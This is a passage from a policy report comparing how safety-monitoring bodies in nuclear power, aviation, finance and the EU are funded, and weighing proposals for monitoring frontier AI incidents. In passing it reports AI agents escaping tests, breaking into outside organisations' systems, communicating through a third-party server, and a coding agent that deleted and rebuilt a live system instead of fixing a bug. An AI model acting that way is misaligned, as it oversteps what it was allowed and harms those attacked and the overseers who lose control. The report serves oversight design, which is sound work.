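Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. This measure is crude because it ignores how well the plants run, but it leaves little to argue about. A utility can't hide a reactor and is unlikely to close one to save on dues. Dues provide most of the budget of about $110 million, which averages $5 million for each of the 22 members. That is ten times what a member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to pay, though these companies are much smaller than Amazon or Google.

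INPO spends most of its money on people. Its 2024 tax return, as reproduced on Siviq's *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* page, shows $83.8 million in pay and benefits out of $113.1 million in spending. In January, Gallier (2026) reported in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that INPO has 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan from the industry. Loans last 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected members to send another 650 people on short assignments in 2025. These people return to their employers knowing how other plants solve their problems. AI developers would find this sharing of staff the hardest part of INPO to copy. Most utilities don't compete for the same customers, but an Anthropic engineer on loan would learn the weaknesses of Google's unreleased models.

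INPO or its international counterpart visits each plant roughly every two years. The larger reviews have involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine areas from maintenance to fire protection. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the result in person. Between visits, INPO staff check operating data from every plant for early signs of decline, and each monitoring leader is responsible for about six plants.

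INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant. If a utility ignores its criticism, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, this peer pressure worked only after the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its case against the utility's management, which forced out the two top executives in 1988.

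A poor INPO evaluation can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because utilities have told INPO to give their evaluation reports to their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Charging utilities for each incident they report would give them a reason to hide incidents, but they gain little by doing so when premiums depend on an inspector's judgement.

The reports otherwise stay confidential. Members may not pass them on or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they must keep them out of lawsuits if they can. But when INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility so that the utility can report it to the NRC. If the utility doesn't, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out.

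### Has INPO made plants safer?

INPO says it has helped bring about large improvements over 45 years. The typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its possible output, and rates of industrial accidents and radiation exposure are near record lows. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, said INPO made today's safety levels possible, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

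None of this separates INPO's effect from everything else that changed. Every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities learned from experience. Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That is evidence about reliability, but serious accidents are too rare for anyone to show directly that INPO has prevented one.

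INPO does publish some unflattering trends. Emergency shutdowns (scrams) rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO also wants to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level, and concedes that this has been difficult.

The link with reliability helps to explain why members keep paying. Jeff Place, who leads INPO's work with the industry, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, or twice the average member's annual dues. A utility that prevents one scram has recovered its dues, even without counting any benefit to the public. An AI developer that stops its agents from escaping a test avoids some embarrassment and legal expense, but this doesn't usually make its model run any better.

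New companies are less convinced. According to Camacho, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers see red tape because they haven't experienced the gains in reliability. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

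INPO therefore has complete membership in large part because one accident shocked companies with similar plants. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum found a monitoring fund, they shouldn't expect the next generation of developers to join on their own.

A private body's success can also be used to justify weakening the regulator. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans for fewer federal inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO may deserve credit for that culture, but it has been backed by a regulator, so it would be a mistake to treat its success as a reason to cut public oversight.

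### Aviation's third party

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted reports of near misses like United's to reach everybody. It realised that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In April 1976 it asked NASA, which could not punish them, to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and receive the reports. The FAA explained, in a statement NASA quotes, that this would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. The FAA pays for the system,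 but NASA removes the names before anyone at the FAA can use a report.

Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity covers only unintentional violations by pilots with no other violation in the previous five years, and it excludes crimes and accidents. This gives pilots a reason to report early, since the FAA may learn of the mistake some other way.

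By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts (NASA, 2017), or roughly one alert for every 230 reports. The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad reporting of near misses would make the serious ones hard to spot. The aviation figures suggest that most reports would lead to no warning, but they also show that a central desk can handle hundreds of reports a day.

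The desk copes partly by processing only some reports in full. Linda Connell, who then directed the system, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days. Staff then contacted the reporter, wrote a summary and added it to the public database for only 20% of reports. The number of reports was breaking records, but funding had been flat since 1997. If a budget doesn't grow with the number of reports, a system that earns more trust and so receives more reports has less money to handle each one. AI incidents could increase much faster than flights, so a monitoring fund's income would need to be tied in some way to its workload.

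Nobody can calculate how many crashes the system has prevented. The number of alerts only measures how much work was done. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it rises both when flying gets more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report. In June 2025, 49 years after the system began, the federal government was asking pilots how effective they thought it was, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association. AOPA speaks highly of the system, which is some evidence in its favor because the system would be useless without pilots' trust.

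AI developers could easily copy the separation between the agency that pays and the agency that reads the reports. Immunity would help them less than it helps pilots. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear because it controls licensing. Developers also fear losing customers and getting bad press, which no regulator can promise to prevent. Anonymity is also easier to protect among pilots, who numbered more than 600,000 in the United States in 2012, than among the few frontier AI developers.

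The aviation model might work better for the developers' employees. Many people at a company like OpenAI could have seen the alerts of June and July, and they fear for their jobs much as pilots fear for their licences. A report from one of them would still identify the company, but not necessarily the person who wrote it.

### Tiered dues among financial firms

FS-ISAC has shared warnings about cyberattacks among banks, insurers and other financial firms for more than two decades. In 2004, basic membership was free and included critical alerts by email, while four paid packages cost between $750 and $49,950 a year (CU Times, 2004). No government agency could see what members shared. By 2015, the basic price was $250, with a discount for small credit unions (CU Times, 2015).

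FS-ISAC now has nine tiers of dues, nominally based on a firm's exposure to cyber risk. It judges exposure from assets, revenue and the number of customers whose trades the firm clears, so dues depend mostly on size. This avoids the expense of scoring each firm's security, but a careful bank pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

FS-ISAC's revenue rose from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, which takes its figures from tax returns. Membership growth cannot explain the recent increase. FS-ISAC had 5,200 members in early 2015 and reported "more than 5,000" for 2024, but its revenue nearly tripled over that period. Average revenue per member, which includes income other than dues, rose from about $3,400 to about $10,000. Financial firms have evidently come to value the service, or at least to think that they would look bad without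 it. Their payments do not show whether membership makes attacks less frequent or less damaging.

A shared monitoring body can get into financial difficulty even with thousands of paying members in a rich industry. FS-ISAC lost money every year from 2018 to 2021, about $13.5 million in all, and at the end of 2020 it owed more than it owned.

FS-ISAC members that pay more also have more influence. Only members in the top five tiers can vote for the board, according to the tax return on Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc* page, though those in lower tiers may stand for election. INPO gives each member one vote, however many reactors it has. One vote each may suit a small group of large companies, but the biggest payers in a group of thousands would probably not accept it.

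The tiers also receive different services. Under FS-ISAC's 2025 chart, the smallest members get one login to its alert platform and the largest get an unlimited number. The bottom three tiers are excluded from the regular calls about regional threats. The two lowest tiers cannot get automated warnings that a computer can act on directly, and the next three pay extra for them. This is a sensible way to sell a service, but it gives the least help to firms that probably have the smallest security teams. Those firms should get the most help if an industry is only as safe as its weakest member.

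Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals and other health organisations, bases its fees on revenue but gives every member the same benefits. Organisations with less than $100 million in revenue pay $2,400 a year, and those with between $10 billion and $15 billion pay $30,000. As a share of revenue, a hospital with $50 million still pays about twenty times as much as a company with $12 billion. An AI fund could also give every member the same benefits but charge the largest members much more.

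These organisations mostly watch for outside attackers, which limits what they could do about AI incidents. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the US government's plan for an AI-ISAC, argues that existing centers are enough because AI is just one of many tools attackers use. That argument is reasonable for criminals who use AI, but it fits less well for the Hugging Face breach, where the attackers were a developer's own agents.

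### When the subsidy stops

MS-ISAC, the ISAC for state and local governments, shows what can happen when a body loses its main funder. For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let it offer free membership to states, cities, schools and hospitals. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, paid for the affected work itself until the remaining federal funding ended on 30 September, then began charging fees. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that a push to renew the funding had failed.

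MS-ISAC had 18,574 members when its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which cost nearly 500 local bodies their shared view of threats. Kentucky left because it did not think membership was worth the price. Many others had already passed their budgets for the year when they were asked to pay.

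The fees look modest, but ordinary membership is priced well above the subsidy lost to the $10 million cut, which was about $540 per member. A single organisation pays up to $1,495 a year if its annual budget is below $25 million and $29,995 if its budget is above $1 billion, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. A state can cover all its public bodies for between $175,000 and $850,000, depending on its population. The smallest organisations can apply for a free first year.

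The Center for Internet Security also says that its state-wide memberships cover close to 28,000 organisations, more than ever before, but this figure counts every body entitled to the service. The membership of 5,618 that it reported to Cybersecurity Dive is the better guide to how many organisations take part. An AI fund could likewise make itself look more successful by counting every company that uses a member's models.

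The quality of the warnings seems to have held up better than the membership. John Gilligan, the center's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that its threat information was as good as before. MS-ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices, though all its main data sources have shrunk slightly. The members who left are less safe, but they may have contributed little data, in which case a fund can keep most of its knowledge even after most of its members leave.

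Outsiders get some of the information after a delay. Advisories typically appear on the public website within 72 hours of going to members, and scrubbed versions of longer analyses follow about two weeks later, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. A monitoring fund could use the same arrangement to give developers a reason to pay while still informing the public eventually, though two weeks would have been too long for Hugging Face in July.

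The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue came close to a more sudden failure. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that defenders can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue on a federal contract, and anyone can use it for free. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would run out the next day. The government extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

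The catalogue had no members it could charge and no other large funder. Within a month, some of its board members had announced a foundation to take it over, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had opened its own database. Competing databases would protect against the loss of any one, but they could bring back the confusion that the catalogue's numbers were meant to end.

Free warnings for everybody were the right policy in both cases, but one government's budget was a poor way to fund them. A second funder, a long notice period and a reserve would help. At the end of 2024, INPO's net assets would have covered about eight months of its spending, and FS-ISAC's between five and six. The Frontier Model Forum built a good reserve in its first year, saving nearly as much as it spent, although its spending has probably grown considerably since.

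### Fees that nobody can refuse

US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm that refuses to pay has to leave the business. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises all of this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

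FINRA's main charges are a fee on each firm's gross revenue, a fee for each registered employee and a small fee on sales of securities. Together with other fees, they bring in more than $1 billion a year. Using several measures makes the fees harder to avoid, because a firm that books its revenue elsewhere still has staff and makes trades. The income is also steadier, because headcount doesn't collapse when trading slows. AI developers could combine revenue, training compute and usage in the same way, though this would require more paperwork.

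Its board reserves seats for small, medium and large firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. At INPO, by contrast, chief executives of member companies fill the board, and outsiders serve only on an advisory council.

Compulsory funding did not guarantee good monitoring. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board examined how FINRA's inspectors had missed two huge frauds, by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. It found that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford years earlier but had not followed them up properly, partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over the offshore bank certificates he sold.

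In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Listed companies pay most of it, in proportion to their market value, though those worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Brokers pay a smaller part. The audit firms pay little, so a firm that dislikes an inspection can't threaten to withhold the money for the next one.

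The fee is also easy to collect, because an auditor is not allowed to sign a clean opinion for a company whose fee is overdue, and a listed company needs one. AI has no exact equivalent, but a cloud provider could perhaps check that a developer had paid before renting it enough computing power to train a frontier model.

The PCAOB is unusual in publishing a rough measure of audit quality. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate how common serious deficiencies are across all audits. The drop from 2023 to 2024 could also come from a change in which audits were picked.

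The PCAOB's confidential inspection plans have also leaked. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI monitoring body would recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers, and it would hold secrets far more valuable than an inspection schedule.

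The EU's fee on large online platforms is the closest precedent in one respect, because it falls on a few very large technology companies, some of which also build frontier AI. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them the cost of that supervision. Each provider's share depends mainly on how many users it has, and no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year.

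Because the cap depended on profit, a provider that made no profit owed nothing, however many users it had, and the others had to cover its share. Meta complained about this. The same cap would be a bigger problem for AI, because some leading developers make no profit.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission decisions that had set them. The court ruled that the law required the Commission to set out its method for counting users in a delegated act (a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block), not in the individual fee decisions. It left the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method in that form.

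So the Commission lost even though the court did not reject users as a basis for the charge. European law doesn't bind New York, but the state still has to choose its own formula. It would be prudent to put the formula, and the method for measuring its inputs, in a formal rule before sending the first invoice.

### What carries over to AI developers

Peer pressure should be at least as practical among frontier developers as it is among INPO's 22 members, because there are few enough developers for all their chief executives to meet together. Funding is more fragile. If Frontier Model Forum members pay equal fees, the departure of one would cut the Forum's dues by a sixth. The average INPO member provides less than a twentieth of INPO's dues, and most departures would barely affect FS-ISAC's funding.

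One company's warnings are more useful to others when they all use similar technology. Nearly all American reactors are of two broad types, so when one plant finds a crack in its pipes, dozens of others know where to look. INPO runs separate programmes of specialist visits for each type. Frontier models also resemble one another, and several developers have used the same testing company, but the resemblance may not last. INPO's trouble with reactor start-ups began when their designs no longer resembled its members' plants.

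The more effective schemes tend to be backed by a regulator with real powers. The NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom, and the SEC backs FINRA. Even the lenient aviation system depends on the FAA's power to punish, because pilots have no use for immunity if they face no penalty. Frontier developers face much weaker enforcement. A safe harbour could rely on the threat of New York's fines for failing to report, but these fines are small for companies of this size.

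Size is harder to measure for AI developers than for companies in most of these industries. It is easy to count reactors and registered brokers or look up share prices, but the EU ended up in court over how to count users. Training compute and AI revenue also look hard to measure.

A scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, is unambiguous, and every nuclear operator records it in the same way, so INPO can say whether this year was worse than last. Aviation takes a looser approach. People can report anything they believe made flying less safe, and NASA sorts the reports. AI developers don't yet have an event as clearly defined as a scram, and they disagree about even the serious cases. Anthropic published its models' break-ins, while Google thought Gemini's were too harmless to disclose.

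## Which funding arrangements have been proposed for frontier AI?

Most proposals for new oversight of frontier AI would fund model testing or standards writing, and would cover incident monitoring only by extension. They are also much vaguer about money than the rules that fund nuclear inspectors or brokers' regulators, and few specify an amount. Among those that do, a 2025 plan would charge developers 0.05% of their AI investment, and a 2026 plan calls for about $50 million, mainly from philanthropists.

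### A standards body run by developers

In July 2026 Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI, funded mostly by industry and backed by the US government. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

SAFA grew out of this idea but no longer includes a role for government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the world's biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early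 in 2027. At the end of September, SAFA was still being planned and its name was tentative.

The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

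SAFA would mainly set standards. It would support outside testing of models before release, specify how developers should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, the only part of the plan that directly concerns incident monitoring.

The published accounts don't describe a desk that would receive reports, compare them and warn other developers. Common reporting rules would not provide one, but they would still be useful. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into an outside system would have applied to Gemini's break-ins, regardless of how harmless Google thought they were.

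No budget or dues formula has emerged for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). FINRA is a weak comparison for funding because brokers must belong to it, whereas no law would require developers to belong to SAFA. SAFA's income would therefore depend on developers choosing to belong. If three founders shared the cost equally and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its income. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are also unsettled.

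Much of the money may also go to testing. The working group is discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, because some members doubt that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the resources to keep up.

The strongest objection to SAFA as a monitoring system is that it would cover too few developers. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many open-weight developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. SAFA would therefore start with the companies most willing to join, which are probably the wrong ones to start with if safety depends on the least careful developer.

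Some people in the industry worry that SAFA's standards could keep out open-weight developers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new body would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions in response to public concern.

A separate promise by Anthropic could do more for monitoring than SAFA's rules. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. They might then see an internal alert before the company decides whether to report it. But the promise covers only Anthropic, which can withdraw it.

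### A shared fund for outside assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the most precise formula for industry funding. It proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would pay independent experts to examine models. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could also contribute.

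Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to create something like the German inspection association TÜV before a disaster happens. In the German case, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person.

The fund, not the company under examination, would choose and pay each assessor, because an assessor that depends on one developer's contracts has a reason to be lenient with that developer. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. They also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company and giving them a protected way to report interference.

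In July 2025, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million under the proposal. Spending has since grown. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | 0.05% of it |
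|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | $740 billion | $370 million |

The true figure would be lower because, for example, Amazon also builds warehouses. But even a tenth of $370 million would be about twelve times the Frontier Model Forum's latest published revenue.

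OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, and the formula may miss it because rent often counts as an operating cost instead of capital spending. Amazon could therefore owe money for a data centre in which Anthropic trains its models, while Anthropic owed little. If the fund also counted rented computing, it would charge twice for the same machines.

Capital spending can also fall quickly. If investors cut funding and developers stopped building data centres, the fund's income would collapse while hundreds of millions of people went on using existing models. Basing the charge on average spending over several years would make the drop more gradual.

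The plan is for assessments of models, so it would cover incident monitoring only if the fund interpreted its purpose broadly, but it would suit investigations well. METR relied on computing credit from OpenAI when it investigated OpenAI's own agents. A common fund could have paid for the same work so that METR didn't need the credit, although METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read the transcripts.

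Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by enlarging its AI Safety Fund, with an independent non-profit in charge. Their precedent, the Meridian Institute, is discouraging because it had announced its closure a month before they wrote.

The main weakness is that companies don't have to contribute. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies that undergo outside assessment, and that stronger liability laws will make the discount worth having. These changes would come too late to help a fund that needed money next year.

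### A confidential exchange for incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the industry proposal closest to shared incident monitoring. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, announced it on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the July breach of Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat among the contributors to the first draft.

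Under the draft, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, and anyone affected would get prompt notice. Analysts from different organisations would study the reports together and examine the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice on responding to incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

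This design shares the sensitive reports only among members and publishes the lessons for anyone to use. It also encourages free riding, since a developer could use every published rule without paying or reporting anything.

SAFE gives near misses more weight than the Frontier Model Forum does. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable material, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell also pointed out that existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit agents. When a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to repair or assign a catalogue number.

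The draft's published principles require independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings, but they do not address funding. The Linux Foundation, which published the draft for comment, could use the fee structure of its Agentic AI Foundation, whose members pay $5,000 to $370,000 a year. If ten of the Alliance's members paid the top rate and 110 paid the bottom rate, SAFE would have $4.25 million a year. That would exceed the Forum's latest published revenue but would not pay for many investigations as thorough as METR's.

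SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the draft as the start of an open discussion.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the most informative records, but SAFE would have no power to demand them, and it is doubtful that these companies would submit them voluntarily. The Open Secure AI Alliance also argues on its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, that open models are foundational to secure AI. The draft rules would treat open and closed systems alike, but a developer of closed models might still hesitate to report its worst failures to a group that campaigns for open ones.

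### The American AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking. The Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's cyber office were to set it up together.

By February 2026 they had drafted a memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said the memo offered several options and was still circulating among the departments, and that there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes Andersen as seeking the right balance between government and industry leadership. The accounts of the talk mention no budget, so it is unclear whether taxpayers or members would pay.

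Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group." SAFE appeared six months after that remark, and news of SAFA followed in September. The government was sensible to be cautious about duplicating private work, but the delay has made duplication more likely.

The politics have also become harder. In October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, which had been working on the AI-ISAC, was missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA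 (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The AI-ISAC's purpose may also be too narrow. Under the Action Plan, it would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. That clearly covers a criminal who uses AI to attack a power company. It could be interpreted to cover a developer's own escaped agents, but a center designed for attacks by outsiders might have no procedure for an alert like OpenAI's in June, when nobody yet thought an attack was under way.

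On 12 November a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such a scheme could collect valuable reports like Hugging Face's, but it would miss attacks that victims don't notice. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into had noticed nothing.

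### Other public systems

The government has moved faster on the narrower task of handling reports of software flaws that AI discovers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse for these flaws, and the Treasury and CISA have since launched it as Gold Eagle. It checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones into CISA's existing system for warning software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Companies can choose whether to participate, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains.

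Gold Eagle handles problems like the flaw in JFrog's server software in the July events, but it isn't an incident monitor. It doesn't handle discoveries like the one that hundreds of agents were using that server to communicate, because that was a problem with the agents, which JFrog could not have repaired.

Government testing can also reveal incidents. The week the Alliance announced SAFE, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in potentially harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations. Taxpayers had paid for a finding that concerned every developer. However, an institute set up mainly for testing would need extra staff to collect and compare others' reports year-round.

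Some American policy groups want the US government to keep the public record of AI incidents. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal incident hub, and The Future Society has proposed a national incident database. Public money would suit this work because a published record is a public good, and because it would spare editors from depending on sponsors that profit from alarming news. The AI Incident Database now has to depend on such sponsors.

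A database built from news reports is cheap, judging by the AI Incident Database's modest grants. Reports that no journalist has seen are harder to get. Without a duty to report incidents, or some protection for those who do, a national database would largely repeat what existing ones contain. New York's RAISE Act will create such a duty from January 2027, so a federal database might gain more from an agreement with New York than from hiring more people to read the news.

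A public system that depends on one government's yearly budget can also lose its funding suddenly, as MS-ISAC did. Long-term appropriations would help, but a legislature can usually reverse them. Contributions from several governments would be harder to cut all at once.

### Money from outside industry

Bollinger and colleagues make the fullest case for independent funding. Their June 2026 paper proposes an international monitoring body with a budget of about $50 million over its first two or three years. Most of the money would come from philanthropists, and governments would contribute through international organisations. Funders would commit the money for several years at a time and could not redirect it to other purposes. Bollinger and colleagues regard this as the most valuable possible structural change to AI monitoring.

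The sum comes to $17 million to $25 million a year, roughly six to eight times the Frontier Model Forum's latest published revenue. That is much more than incident databases receive, but developers could raise far more among themselves.

The body would look for AI systems operating outside human control, including minor cases that might be early signs of worse ones. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was assigned a routine bug fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues argue that a monitor designed only for catastrophes would miss events like this.

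Much of the evidence would come from public sources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from AI conversations that users posted online. Internet traffic could also provide evidence. Agents that rely on the most capable models usually have to send requests to one of a few cloud providers, so unexpected traffic to those providers could reveal an agent working where it should not be.

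These methods would work better on deployed systems than on secret experiments. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own research environment, so an outside monitor would probably have seen little before the agents reached the internet. Bollinger and colleagues accept that the body they propose could not demand companies' private records.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend voluntary sharing, modelled on the groups through which financial firms exchange signs of fraud. Cloud providers could pass on unusual patterns without revealing customers' secrets. However, the financial groups took years to build enough trust to work well. Bollinger and colleagues also think that compulsory disclosure is unlikely in the current political climate. That seems too pessimistic for American states, since New York's governor had signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months earlier.

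They acknowledge that philanthropy has weaknesses. The monitoring body would depend on a few rich donors who do not answer to the public and whose beliefs about AI could influence what it looked for. Most such donors are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, so the body might pay less attention to incidents elsewhere. Donors can also lose interest faster than governments change.

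The paper recommends a limit on the share that any one funder or region can provide, but does not suggest a figure. With a limit of 20%, the body would need at least five funders, each giving no more than $10 million. The limit would protect the body from a single donor's demands, but would make the money harder to raise.

Money from a company would still count as company money if it passed through a foundation first. Developers could lend staff or provide computing under strict agreements, but a monitor that ran on a developer's computers would be poorly placed to judge that developer. This concern reasonably applies to arrangements like METR's, even though METR's findings contradicted OpenAI's first account.

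Ring-fencing would protect the body's money for three years, after which the body would have to ask for more money, perhaps when public interest had faded. A permanent endowment would solve this, but at a payout of 4% a year it would need $500 million to provide $20 million annually. It might be more practical to start the body with philanthropic money and continue it with a compulsory levy on developers, under a board that the developers do not appoint. But the levy would bring back industry money, which Bollinger and colleagues want to avoid.

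### Making developers liable for one another

Shared residual liability would make each developer responsible for part of the damage that other developers cause, giving all of them a reason to pay for monitoring. It would not raise a fund in an ordinary year.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) starts from the problem that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and an AI disaster could cost far more. A developer has no financial reason to reduce harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, and victims bear the losses it cannot pay.

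Under Friedman's plan, the other developers would have to cover that remainder, each according to its own level of risk. Friedman borrows the idea from American insurance, where solvent insurers contribute toward claims that an insolvent insurer cannot pay.

Suppose one developer causes $400 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. The others owe the remaining $300 billion, and a developer with a fifth of their combined risk score owes $60 billion. If the chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand each year, that developer's expected bill is $60 million a year. Monitoring that halved the chance would save the others a total of $150 million a year, including $30 million for that developer.

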